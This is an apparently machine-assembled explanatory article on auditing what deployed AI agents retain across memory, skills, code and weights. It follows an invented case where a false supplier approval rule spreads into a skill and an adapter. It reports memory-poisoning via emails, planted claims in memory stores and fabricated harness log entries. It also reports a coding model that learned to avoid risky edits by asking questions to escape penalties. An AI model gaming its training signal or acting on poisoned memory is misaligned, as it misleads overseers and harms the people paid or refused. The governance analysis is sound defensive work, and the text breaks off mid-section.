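# Tracing and withdrawing retained changes in deployed AI agents

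## What a deployed agent keeps, and why it must be traceable

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, and uses each result to choose the next action. Many agents keep something from this work after it ends, such as a note about a customer, a rewritten instruction, a saved procedure or an adjustment to the model itself. A retained change is anything kept this way that can alter how the agent behaves later. Tracing a retained change means finding out where it came from and whether it affected what the agent did. Withdrawing it means ending its effect on future behaviour, which becomes necessary when the change proves false, has expired or came from someone with no authority to make it.

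Businesses already use such agents. Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lists Netflix and Rakuten among the companies whose agents carry lessons from one session to the next.

### Model, harness and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that selects its context (the text it receives for each step), runs its tools and stores its state. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes how the harness interprets a request in the model's output, carries out the operation, such as a web search, and returns the result to the model for its next decision. The harness also holds most of what an agent accumulates. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) includes the system prompt (the standing instructions given in every session), accumulated memory, skill libraries and control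 code in the harness. All of these can change while the model stays the same.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that must add a feature to a large program, run the tests and submit the result for review. Without stored help, the model must keep the program's structure, the team's conventions and its own progress in one fragile prompt. With a fuller harness, project memory supplies the background and skill documents hold the conventions. The model may be the same in both cases, so knowing which model an agent runs is not enough to predict how the agent will behave.

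### The five channels

A channel is the kind of place where a retained change sits, and an artifact is one identifiable item stored there.

Memory is the notes, summaries and similar records that the harness saves outside the model and later puts back into the context. On Anthropic's service for hosted agents, for instance, each session starts with nothing from the previous one unless a developer attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the store as a directory of text documents that the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files.

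Instructions are standing directions, such as the system prompt or a user's stated preferences. Skills and tools are reusable ways of acting. A skill may be a written procedure or a piece of code that the agent loads when a task needs it. Workflow code fixes the order of steps, who must approve an action and which agent receives which job. The last channel is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. They can be changed without retraining the whole model, for example by adding an adapter, a small set of trained weights that sits on top of an unchanged base model. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that the most common technique for making an adapter typically updates less than 1% of the parameters.

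*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different division, with four parts, and groups system prompts with memory. Separating them helps with tracing because a developer usually writes the system prompt, while the agent writes most of its own notes.

The channel matters because it changes what a piece of text can do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. The instruction gains influence each time it moves, though its wording stays the same. It is an untrusted claim on a web page, a preference in long-term memory, and a decision rule in a skill. In a template for tool requests, it can affect purchases and bookings.

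| Channel | Who can write to it | Can a person read it? | How long it lasts | Who shares it | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent, users, developers; outsiders indirectly, through text the agent reads | Usually, if it is text; product summaries may omit items | Across sessions, until deletion or replacement | One user, a team or an organisation | Easy to delete the item; copies may remain elsewhere |
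| Instructions | Developers, administrators, users; some agents rewrite their own | Yes, for those with access | Until someone edits them | One user, a project or an organisation | Easy for a separate line; harder after a rewrite has merged several lessons |
| Skills and tools | Developers, outside suppliers, the agent | Yes, though code takes expertise | Until removal or replacement | Every agent that uses the library | Easy to delete the file; skills modelled on it remain |
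| Workflow code | Developers; some agents edit their own | Yes, with expertise | Until the next change to the code | Everyone on that deployment | Possible, if later code does not depend on it |
| Model weights | A training process, sometimes fed by users' reactions | No | Until the operator replaces the model or unloads the adapter | Everyone served by that model or adapter | Easy to unload a whole adapter; no reliable way to take out one lesson |

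The last column shows the widest gap. An operator can delete a document that the agent retrieves, but removing a harmful pattern that training has written into the weights requires modifying the parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, holds that nobody knows how to do this reliably. The text channels are easier to correct than the weights, but still not easy. For example, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

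### Four levels of learning after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts systems by how their behaviour adapts after release. A frozen system does not adapt, so each query is independent of the last. An in-context system accumulates information during one session, so an early message can affect a later answer, but the effect ends with the session. A storage-based system writes memories and skills to an external store and reads them in later sessions. In a parameter-based system, experience changes the model's weights or the arrangement of the agent's components. One agent can adapt in several of these ways.

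Their notation puts the difference in one expression. The system's state, z, includes whatever it carries from the past: earlier messages, memories, weights and settings. For an input x, the system draws its output from the distribution

p(output | z, x)

that is, the probability of each possible output, given the state and the input. In a frozen system z keeps its release value, z₀, so the distribution depends on x alone. In the other three, an update rule changes z after each exchange, using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. The same question can then have a different distribution of answers in March and in June although nobody has released a new version.

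A very small change in z can change what an agent does. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a code repository with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code showed which. Agents in a new session picked the wrong module every time without memory, but never did when they had one stored record of the decision. The result was the same for a frontier model and a smaller one, over five trials each. A stronger model would not have helped, since the answer was not in the repository. This also makes a false record dangerous, because the agent has no other source to check it against.

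The effect is smaller but still large when other evidence is available. Hagar asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed and varying only a short memory about the user. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points.

### Why a test at release goes out of date

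Suppose a company installs two copies of one released agent, both starting at z₀. Model output is partly random, so the copies may keep different notes even after identical first tasks, and different users make the copies differ further. Each copy's actions also affect what it encounters next. For example, an agent that asks many questions receives more corrections than one that asks none.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, observed this divergence in a tightly controlled experiment. They placed thirteen copies of an agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, all running Claude Opus 4.7 with identical starting files and no assigned task. Every hour they cleared the model's context and restored the island, so experience carried over only through the agent's own files. By the end, eight agents had recorded climbing the island's tallest point, and twelve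 had written down how to combine a jump with a movement. The thirteenth never recorded that technique, never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its run arranging blocks on the ground.

Cloos and colleagues also edited the files directly. Deleting the entries about a technique impaired the later task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved performance. These results are stronger evidence that the files affect behavior than the missing note, which might be a symptom, since an agent that does not climb has little reason to write about climbing. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that transplanting one agent's accumulated memory into another changed the recipient's scores on a battery of personality tests, even though the recipient kept its assigned personality.

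A test at release measures p(output | z₀, x). It remains informative about a deployed copy only while that copy's current state produces similar behaviour, and the test cannot show how long that will be. When the weights are updated, the period can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor, which makes programming software, turns users' reactions into training signals and can ship a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, or more than thirty times a week. Cursor tests each version before shipping it, but it still needed monitoring to catch that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new releases from a provider as continual learning, and Composer is near that boundary,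 but the classification makes little difference to anyone relying on last week's test results.

Testing after every update would solve the problem in principle, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible where updates are frequent and specific to each user. A thousand agents that each store ten notes a day, for example, go through ten thousand new states a day. They propose instead to test agents on long sequences of use before release and to train monitors that forecast how a deployed copy will develop. They warn that if tiny differences in early experience grow into large differences in behaviour, as happens in weather systems, no finite set of uneventful tests can rule out a bad outcome. It is not yet known whether real agents behave this way. Forecasting is useful, but an operator who has already found a bad payment must trace the cause back from the deployed copy, which requires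 a record of what changed it.

Wiping every store at intervals would be even simpler, but it would also delete what makes the agents useful. In Anthropic's announcement, Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents with memory. This figure comes from a customer in a vendor's publicity and is probably a favourable case, but an operator who gets even a fraction of that gain will want to remove only the bad item.

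### An accounts-payable agent

An invented example shows how far one saved item can spread. A company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, collect approvals and issue payments. The company requires two employees to approve every invoice. A supplier's email says that invoices under $5,000 need only one approval, perhaps because that is the supplier's own rule. The agent saves this statement as note N1.

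The agent later condenses N1 and two accurate notes, N2 and N3, into a summary, S1. From S1 it writes a skill, K1, a procedure for processing invoices that asks for a single approval below $5,000. The company then trains an adapter, A1, on transcripts of the agent using K1 successfully:

N1, N2, N3 → S1 → K1 → transcripts → A1

S1, K1 and A1 are derived artifacts, meaning the agent or the company made each of them using an earlier artifact. Fourteen payments go out before an accountant compares N1 with the policy and discovers that N1 is false. By then the rule exists in memory, in a skill and possibly in trained weights. The payments are external effects, outside the agent's state, so correcting the agent does not bring the money back.

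No step in this chain requires an attacker, although Chen and colleagues describe attacks that use the same path from email to memory. They distinguish permission to store an item from permission to let it influence an action. The company had allowed its agent to save facts from emails but had never allowed a supplier to set its payment policy, and nothing in the chain carried that restriction from N1 into K1.

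### What an investigator has to establish

Three questions follow from the case.

1. What exists? The company needs to find N1, S1, K1 and A1, and to know what each was made from.
2. How did it come to affect behaviour? Storage alone proves little. The company has to find out whether N1 or something derived from it was in use for each of the fourteen payments, and whether it changed the outcome.
3. How can its influence be withdrawn? The false rule has to go from every place it reached, preferably without losing N2 and N3.

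Other papers draw up the list differently. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent activity, also covers whether anyone could have tampered with the record and whether an investigator can reproduce the run. Both are conditions for trusting an answer to any of the three questions. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) separates tracing from the ability to intervene, arguing that even a perfect explanation after the event cannot stop an irreversible action. That is plainly right for the fourteen payments, but a good trace shows the operator where to intervene before the fifteenth.

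Different people also need different things from the answers. The operator needs the most detail: every derived artifact, every payment that may have relied on one, and a tested way to remove the rule while the agent keeps working.

A user, here the clerk who works alongside the agent, needs to see at the time of a payment that the approval rule came from a stored note, and to have a way to correct it. Current products partly meet this need. ChatGPT can list the memories, files or emails that contributed to a personalised answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

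Even where the law does not require records, auditors need ones that an outsider can check, because they cannot simply take the operator's word. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of agents in credit decisions, compared existing systems for self-improving agents and concluded that they optimise for task performance and produce no change record intended for a third party. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if an agent keeps learning, auditors need continuing access to its updates and current weights, so a single inspection would not be enough.

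Suppose that one of the fourteen payments went to the wrong firm, an error a second approver would have noticed. The supplier still waiting for its money needs to know that a stored rule, not a fault in its invoice, led to the decision, and it needs someone with the power to correct the error. The text of S1 is of little use to it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a test that fits the supplier's position, which is whether one can follow a single delegated action through authorisation, execution, evidence, intervention and remedy, or whether it disappears into separate logs, policy pages and support queues.

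Even a complete record would not fully answer the supplier's question. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in an AI system. It treats each link as the maintainers' claim about what they changed and why, not as proof of cause. A link from N1 to the misdirected payment would also be a claim rather than proof. To learn whether the agent would have sought a second approval without N1, the company would have to rerun the case with the note and everything derived from it removed.

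## Recording what exists across memory, skills, code and weights

The company has to know that N1, S1, K1 and A1 exist before it can remove the false approval rule or rerun a payment without it. Three are text and A1 is a file of weights, but an inventory gives all four the same kind of entry so that an operator can search them together and follow the links between them.

### The fields of one entry

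*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes a minimal record for the plans, criteria and evidence tables that an agent produces while working toward a final document. The record lists each item's identity, role, scope, status and dependencies, and the items it replaced. This is a good starting point for retained changes, but they need a few more fields because they can come from outsiders and can remain after the facts behind them stop being true.

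The identifier is a permanent name for the item, and the version distinguishes one state of it from the next. The content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents. Any edit produces a different hash, and the calculation works on a file of weights as well as on a sentence. An investigator uses the channel to decide where to look. The sources are whatever the author used to make the item, and they lead from N1 to A1.

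Author and authority are separate fields because the person or system that wrote an item may have had no right to make the change, as with N1. Scope is the set of cases the item applies to. Expiry is the date or event after which the agent should stop using the item, and the last field records what replaced it.

The four entries might look like this just after the accountant has corrected N1:

| Field | N1 | S1 | K1 | A1 |
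|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AP-note-1 | AP-summary-1 | AP-skill-1 | AP-adapter-1 |
| Content hash | Hash of the note's text | Hash of the summary's text | Hash of the skill file | Hash of the weights file |
| Channel | Memory | Memory | Skills and tools | Model weights |
| Version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, for one named base model |
| Author | The agent | The agent | The agent | A training job that a named engineer started |
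| Sources | The supplier's email | N1, N2, N3 | S1 | Transcripts of runs with K1; the base model; the training settings |
| Authority | May save facts from emails; may not set policy | The same limit as N1 | The same limit; nobody approved a new policy | Approval to train; no approval of the rule |
| Scope | This supplier's invoices | All invoices | All invoices | Every task that runs with the adapter |
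| Expiry | 90 days, unless someone confirms the note | When any of its sources expires | When S1 expires | When K1 expires or the base model changes |
| Replaced by | Version 2: every invoice needs two approvals | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

Comparing the entries reveals two problems. The rule covered one supplier's invoices in N1 but every supplier's in S1, although nobody had decided to extend it. Only N1 has a replacement, so three later versions of the same mistake are still in use.

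Rosen and Rosen distinguish an addition, which leaves earlier items in force, from a replacement, which takes the old item out of use but keeps it in the history. Some roles allow only one current item for a given scope. If a second appears, their design reports a conflict instead of letting the agent choose. This check could have stopped the first of the fourteen payments if the company had entered its own policy under the role "approval rule", because N1 would then have shown up as a second current rule. But the check works only if the agent labels N1 as an approval rule rather than a fact about a supplier. Rosen and Rosen propose a data model and don't measure how often agents label items correctly.

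Entries for weights can go out of date quickly. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, points out that a hash of the weights stops identifying the robot after its first update in the field. So if the company trains A1 further, the adapter needs a new version and hash, even if its file name stays the same.

### From a list of versions to four graphs

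A list of versions might show that K1 has had one version and the system prompt six, but not which versions ran together, what depends on K1, or whether anyone approved it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) addresses this by adapting the methods software engineers use to track which component versions make up a release.

In ACM, which dates from August 2026, an edit never overwrites an item. It creates a new revision with its own identifier and hash. A release baseline is a fixed set of exact revisions, from which an operator can reconstruct the configuration of an earlier release. ACM then arranges the revisions, and what happened to them, in four linked graphs:

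| Graph | What it contains | A question it answers about the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The agent's components and the dependencies between them | Which parts of the agent depend on K1? |
| Evolution | Which revisions replaced earlier ones or came from them | Where did K1 come from, and is there a newer revision? |
| Assurance | The policies that apply to each revision, and the evidence that it meets them | Did anyone check K1 against the approval policy? |
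| Runtime | Events from actual runs, each linked to the exact revision behind it | Which revision of the agent made the seventh payment? |

The configuration graph matters most when an item proves wrong. ACM marks the changed revision, then whatever depends on it, and repeats until a pass marks nothing new. Each type of link has a rule that determines whether the mark passes along it, and whether a marked item needs a fresh review before further use or only carries a warning. Quessadda-Vial compared this procedure with a check of direct dependents alone, on a configuration of thirteen items. ACM found all nine affected items, and the direct check found six. Quessadda-Vial built the configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so the result shows that a one-step check can miss affected items, but it can't be used to estimate how many such a check would miss in a real company.

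ACM suits K1 better than N1. Quessadda-Vial lists long-term memory and continual learning among the things ACM does not yet cover. ACM's basic design also assumes that running an agent does not change its configuration, but an agent that saves notes does change it. A company could work around this by treating every saved note as a new revision. It would also have to record the path from N1 through S1 to K1 as dependencies in the configuration graph, because ACM puts derivation in the evolution graph, which it does not search for affected items.

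### Logging sources as the agent writes

These graphs are useful only if they include each artifact's sources. The harness can log the sources when it saves the artifact, or an investigator can reconstruct them later from whatever logs survive.

Logging sources at the time of writing is more reliable. When the agent writes S1, the harness has just placed N1, N2 and N3 in the context, so it can save that list with the summary. The list may include items that the model ignored, but an investigator can discard an irrelevant item more easily than find a missing one. However, every write has to pass through code that keeps such a list, and each memory product has its own format.

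*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) defines a common format for memory with five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge and expire. It sorts memories into facts, past events, procedures and emotional associations. A request to remember something must specify the agent, the type of memory and the content. It can also include a source, a confidence between 0 and 1, an expiry time and a flag that hides the item until a person approves it. Forget normally performs a soft delete, which hides the item from the agent but keeps it for auditors, while a hard delete removes it.

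With these fields, N1 could have listed the supplier's email as its source, and a reviewer could have rejected it before the agent used it. But the approval flag is off by default, and Munirathinam acknowledges that memorywire stores a planted statement just as it would a true one. The format also has no separate field for parent items, so the link from S1 to N1 would have to go into free-form metadata, which two of the five memory stores Munirathinam tested do not fully preserve.

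Munirathinam ran sixteen checks on each of those five stores. Sixty-eight of the eighty checks passed, and the suite skipped the other twelve because of known limits in the stores. Some of the skipped checks bear directly on withdrawal. One store, Cognee, does not expose a stable identifier for each item, so a memorywire request to delete a single item by its identifier has no effect there. The program only adds rows to the audit log, but anyone who can write to the database file can alter or delete them. Munirathinam also tested whether the source field helps to clean a store after an attacker has planted false items.

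### Rebuilding the links afterwards

Often nobody logged the sources, so an investigator has only a chronological list of the agent's tool calls. The order doesn't reliably show which calls depend on which, since a call may use a result from fifty steps earlier and be unrelated to the call just before it. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that recovers these dependencies from such lists.

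The program takes from each result any strings that could identify it later, such as a file name, a storage number or a web address. It then searches for those strings in later calls. Let K(e_j) be the identifying strings of an item e_j that came out of call j, and let refs(c_i) be the references in the arguments of call i. The program draws a link from the item to the call when

K(e_j) ∩ refs(c_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

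that is, when the later call mentions at least one of the item's identifiers. A shared value or search term is weaker evidence and produces only a candidate link. A language model then reviews the draft and suggests changes, and the program rejects any suggestion that breaks the order of time or refers to an item that does not exist. Exact links, candidates and the language model's edits keep separate labels, so an auditor can see what supports each one.

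In the payment case, a call that opened N1's file would give an exact link from the note to that call. The link from S1 to K1 may be harder to recover. If S1 was already in the context when the agent wrote K1, the log may contain no identifier for S1 and show only the same words about a single approval and $5,000. Those shared words would give a candidate link, but so could any other document that mentions $5,000.

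Wu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. No benchmark with known correct links exists yet. They have marked up only ten logs by hand, with 234 links in total, and have not tested the program on very long logs or large collections.

Timing alone recovers much less. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent and found 24 pairs in which one session read a file that another had written. A rule that linked sessions when one began within ten minutes of the other's end caught only six of these pairs. The median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days. The study matched files by location, not content, so a few of the 24 pairs may be false. It also found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, so a log of requests without results would list changes that did not happen.

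AgentTrails can recover a link after the event wherever an exact reference survives, so Khan and Kumar K S slightly overstate the case when they conclude that nobody can add this kind of evidence later. But no method can recover a source that left no mark in any log, as may happen when an agent writes a summary from memory.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

The operator may have a reason to edit the inventory after a costly mistake, so an auditor needs some assurance that nobody has. The usual protection is an append-only log, to which programs can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones, together with a chain of hashes. In the system that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested, each hash depends on the one before it:

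h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry in a standard written form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, the stored hash for that entry no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash only moves the mismatch to entry 41, whose stored hash was calculated using the old hash of entry 40.

Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, therefore lets the operator save a copy of the latest hash in a separate append-only store. A complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with such a copy. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular secret key approved an entry.

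These methods protect an entry but do not show that it is true. The payment rule in N1, for example, is false even if N1 is perfectly preserved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a stored hash does not by itself prove who wrote something, whether they had the authority to write it, or whether it is correct.

They do not show that the log is complete either. If a crash destroys the last ten entries, the chain is shorter but every remaining link still matches. Shaw reproduced this with a database that confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the system had already sent to its clients, and every chain still passed verification. Shaw then tested the system as designed, which gives no answer until the entry is on disk. In 70 runs with thirteen kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, the log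 lost none of the decisions that reached a client.

That design guards against missing entries but produces some extra ones. In the same runs, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its deadline, and 287 requests got no answer even though the log contained a decision. An entry therefore proves that the system made a decision, but the agent may not have acted on it.

A harness can also omit events from its own log, because of a fault or tampering. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's own log. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log outside the harness exposed all 28. An outside log still misses any action that can bypass it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident recorder, excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events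 that reach the recorder. The company's safest arrangement would be to have the memory store, the skill library and the training system each log their own writes, because the agent's harness could not then skip an entry.

### Recording a deletion

The company may have to erase N1's text, which seems to conflict with keeping an append-only log. Qin and colleagues propose recording forgetting as a signed event, so that the content is deleted but an entry remains to show an auditor that a removal took place. They argue that a deletion without such an entry is worse than no deletion, since it breaks the audit trail at the point where investigators need it.

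Their proposal is part of a wider scheme that separates a robot's identity from its weights. The operator writes a document stating what the robot may do, what kinds of memory it may hold and who may update it, and a hash of that document serves as the robot's identity. The robot can learn freely within those limits, but widening them requires the operator's signature. Under a similar rule, a skill that reduced the number of approvals could not have taken effect without the company's consent. Qin and colleagues have built many of the parts in their own research system, but know of no demonstration that follows one robot through the whole cycle.

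*aiAuthZ* provides a working method for the deletion. It encrypts the contents of each log entry and calculates the chain from hashes of those contents. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because the hashes have not changed. If the company applied this to N1, the entry would keep its identifier, its hash and its link to S1, which the company needs to trace K1 and A1.

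Even a hash can reveal what a short note said, because anyone who guesses the wording can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Including a secret value in the hash prevents this as long as the value stays secret, and destroying the value along with the text prevents it permanently.

### What records cost and what they expose

One objection to keeping full records is that they are expensive and dangerous to hold. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log records, across 16 of their 45 sessions. Most were in the agent's messages and the instructions it passed to tools. Logs from an accounts-payable agent would also contain bank details and suppliers' correspondence.

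One option is to store less. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype keeps only permitted fields, replaces file locations with hashes and discards message text before it saves anything. The log contained no credential-like strings. It took up about 15 MB for more than five months of one developer's work, 20% of the space of the raw records, and a laptop verified the whole chain in a third of a second. However, a log without contents can show that a note changed but not what was in it, and an investigator who wants to rerun a payment will need the missing text.

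The company can keep the contents in a separate encrypted store, put only references in the log, and limit who may open the store. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts contents by default and can disclose single events. An auditor could then read the entries for the fourteen payments without seeing the rest. Deleting contents after a fixed period also reduces exposure, but a short period would remove contents still needed for tracing. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, more than half of the links between sessions arose after a seven-day limit would have passed.

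The delay depends largely on whether the agent must wait for the record to reach the disk. Shaw found that writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time for each decision at low load, and that one customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. Shaw also cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests a second when it held records in a buffer and about 242 when it forced each one to disk. Saving an item through memorywire took a median of 37.8 milliseconds. Each figure comes from a single machine, so these results indicate rough magnitude and not what a large installation would achieve.

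Logging 10,000 new notes a day in an inventory would take only about three minutes at the rate Shaw measured. Logging each time an agent retrieves a note or loads a skill would produce far more entries. Without them, though, the company could show that K1 existed on the day of each payment but not that the agent had opened it.

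## How a stored item comes to affect a decision

K1 can stay in the skill library for months without changing a payment. It can affect a payment only if the harness loads it into a run and the agent follows it. Activation is the moment when the harness retrieves, loads or executes a stored artifact, so that it can affect a decision.

Chen and colleagues, in a survey of 683 papers, distinguish state from reusable influence, which an inventory tends to treat as the same thing. State is any information that remains available after the event that produced it. Reusable influence is the capacity of that information to shape behaviour in a later context. A stored item can have no current influence and gain some when a search returns it or someone moves it to another channel. The company's inventory therefore lists items that could have affected the fourteen payments, without showing which ones did.

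### From storage to payment

Suppose an invoice for $3,200 arrives some days after the agent wrote S1. The harness searches the memory store for text about invoices, finds S1 and copies it into the context for the next model call. The model responds with a request to pay after one approval, and the harness carries it out. Each step could leave a different event in the log:

| Step | Log event that would show it | What the event leaves open |
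|---|---|---|
| The agent stores S1 | A write event with the identifier, version and sources | Whether anything ever reads S1 |
| A search returns S1 | A search event with the query and the items returned | Whether the text reached the model |
| The harness places S1 in the context | A delivery event, tied to one model call, with the exact text inserted | Whether the model used it |
| The model relies on S1 | None; an investigator has to infer this from later steps | Whether the agent would have done the same without S1 |
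| The harness issues the payment | A tool-call event with the amount, the approvals and the result | Which stored item led to it |

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a system called MemUse that records these events for memory. It logs when a memory system creates, changes, searches for or delivers an item, and when the harness removes or rewrites earlier messages. It takes the delivered text from the requests sent to the model, because some harnesses insert memories into a request without saving them in their own history. The exact text matters because if a length limit cut S1 off before the sentence about approvals, that delivery could not have passed on the false rule.

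The other channels need different log events. For K1, the log should show which version of the skill file the harness loaded or ran. A1 produces no search or delivery event, because an adapter is used for every response while it is loaded. The only way to record its activation is to log the adapter's version with each model call.

### Permission to shape a decision

Chen and colleagues use the term "activation authority" for the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action, as distinct from permission to store it. According to the survey, many cases where an agent ignores this difference are examples of a familiar security fault, in which a program checks an item when it arrives but not again when it uses the item for something more serious.

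Ranking highly in a search does not give a stored item this right. S1 will rank highly in a search about invoice approvals because of its topic, but its topic has no bearing on whether a supplier may set the company's policy. The right can also lapse. For example, if a company approves a skill while its agent can only draft payments, that approval should not carry over once the agent can issue them.

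The survey ranks the roles an item can have from least to most authority: observation, evidence, task context, procedure and action. The false rule moves up most of this scale with little change in wording. N1 might read, "The supplier's email says that invoices under $5,000 need one approval." This is a true report of what someone said. When the agent writes S1, it omits the source and states the rule as fact: "Invoices under $5,000 need one approval." In K1, the rule becomes an instruction: "If the invoice is under $5,000, collect one approval and issue the payment." Nobody at the company approved either change of role, and no program prompted anyone to do so.

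Chen and colleagues propose a test for such promotions. The new role needs its own authorisation, the old item's limits must still hold where the new one applies, nobody may have discarded evidence against it, and the link back to the source must remain recoverable. K1's new role was never authorised, and K1 exceeds the old limits because N1 covered one supplier and K1 covers them all. The agent also never compared the rule with the company's written policy, which was the obvious evidence against it. The only condition K1 can meet is the link back to N1, and only if the company kept the inventory.

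Success at the task does not fix any of these problems. Invoices move faster with one approval, so an agent that keeps whatever works has a reason to keep K1. The survey treats such success as evidence that an update is useful, but that evidence does not give permission to reuse the update more widely.

### What consolidation does to an item's status

Memory systems consolidate long histories by rewriting them into short, reusable entries. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) measures how often consolidation gives a claim more authority than its source had. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, contains 350 pairs of histories, and both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim directly, so the agent may act on it. In the other, the claim comes only from a source that cannot authorise the action, such as a tool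 result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. One of the seven types of pair, in which a procedure from outside must not become a standing rule, is almost the same as the case of N1.

They define the error with two sets. Let Π(ℓ) be the uses that the source's authority label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) the uses that the stored memory m implies. Consolidation has wrongly upgraded the claim when

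Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ)

that is, when the memory implies at least one use that its source did not permit. N1's source permits the agent to tell a clerk what the supplier wrote. The wording of S1 also implies that the agent may decide how many approvals to collect.

Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems, on each of seven models. Wrong upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided them only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims. Overall, the systems upgraded 17.8% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and dropped the other 74.0%, so about two in three of the stored claims lost their limits. When the instructions forced the models to keep the claim, the share upgraded rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker's identity, any uncertainty and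 any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues tested what agents do with such memories by giving the claim directly to seven models and varying what came with it. An ideal agent would act in all the authorised cases and no others.

| What the agent received | Acted in unauthorised cases | Acted in authorised cases |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
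| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with the strictest label of any source in the history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with both its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, agents acted about equally often whether or not they had authority, so the text had lost the information they needed. The warning and the strictest label each made them act less often in both cases. Agents distinguished the two cases only when the particular claim was correctly labelled.

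Labels also worked when a model assigned them automatically. In a full run from history to action, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them. To assign the labels, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a program then labelled the memory according to whether that message came from a user, the assistant or a tool, with tool results getting the most restrictive label. That label would suit an email the agent opened with a tool but not the company's own policy database if the agent also reads that through a tool, so an operator would have to list the tools whose results carry authority.

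The wording of a stored item also affects decisions. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that an employee had been promoted. Both rewrote it as a confident statement of fact in every trial, while a store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models deciding access requests different wordings of a false claim that the employee was an administrator. When the claim was stated as plain fact, every model wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding that a user had said so made almost no difference to four of the five. "Rumor has it" reduced wrongful grants to zero in four of the five, but most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain fact.

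This suggests that adding the words "the supplier's email says" would not have made N1 safe. It fits the 40.5% in the table, where describing the source in words helped only a little. Kwon found that a second source was a more dependable remedy. When the agent could also consult a correct staff directory, all three models tested made every decision correctly. The tests were small and built by hand, they used models that newer ones have since replaced, and the directory was always right. Even so, looking up the company's written policy before each payment would take little work and give the accounts-payable agent such a second source.

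### Delivered to the agent, or used by it

Finding S1 in the context of a payment run does not by itself show that S1 affected the decision. Xu and colleagues tested how much can be inferred from an item's presence in context by applying MemUse to 8,000 recorded runs of coding tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations.

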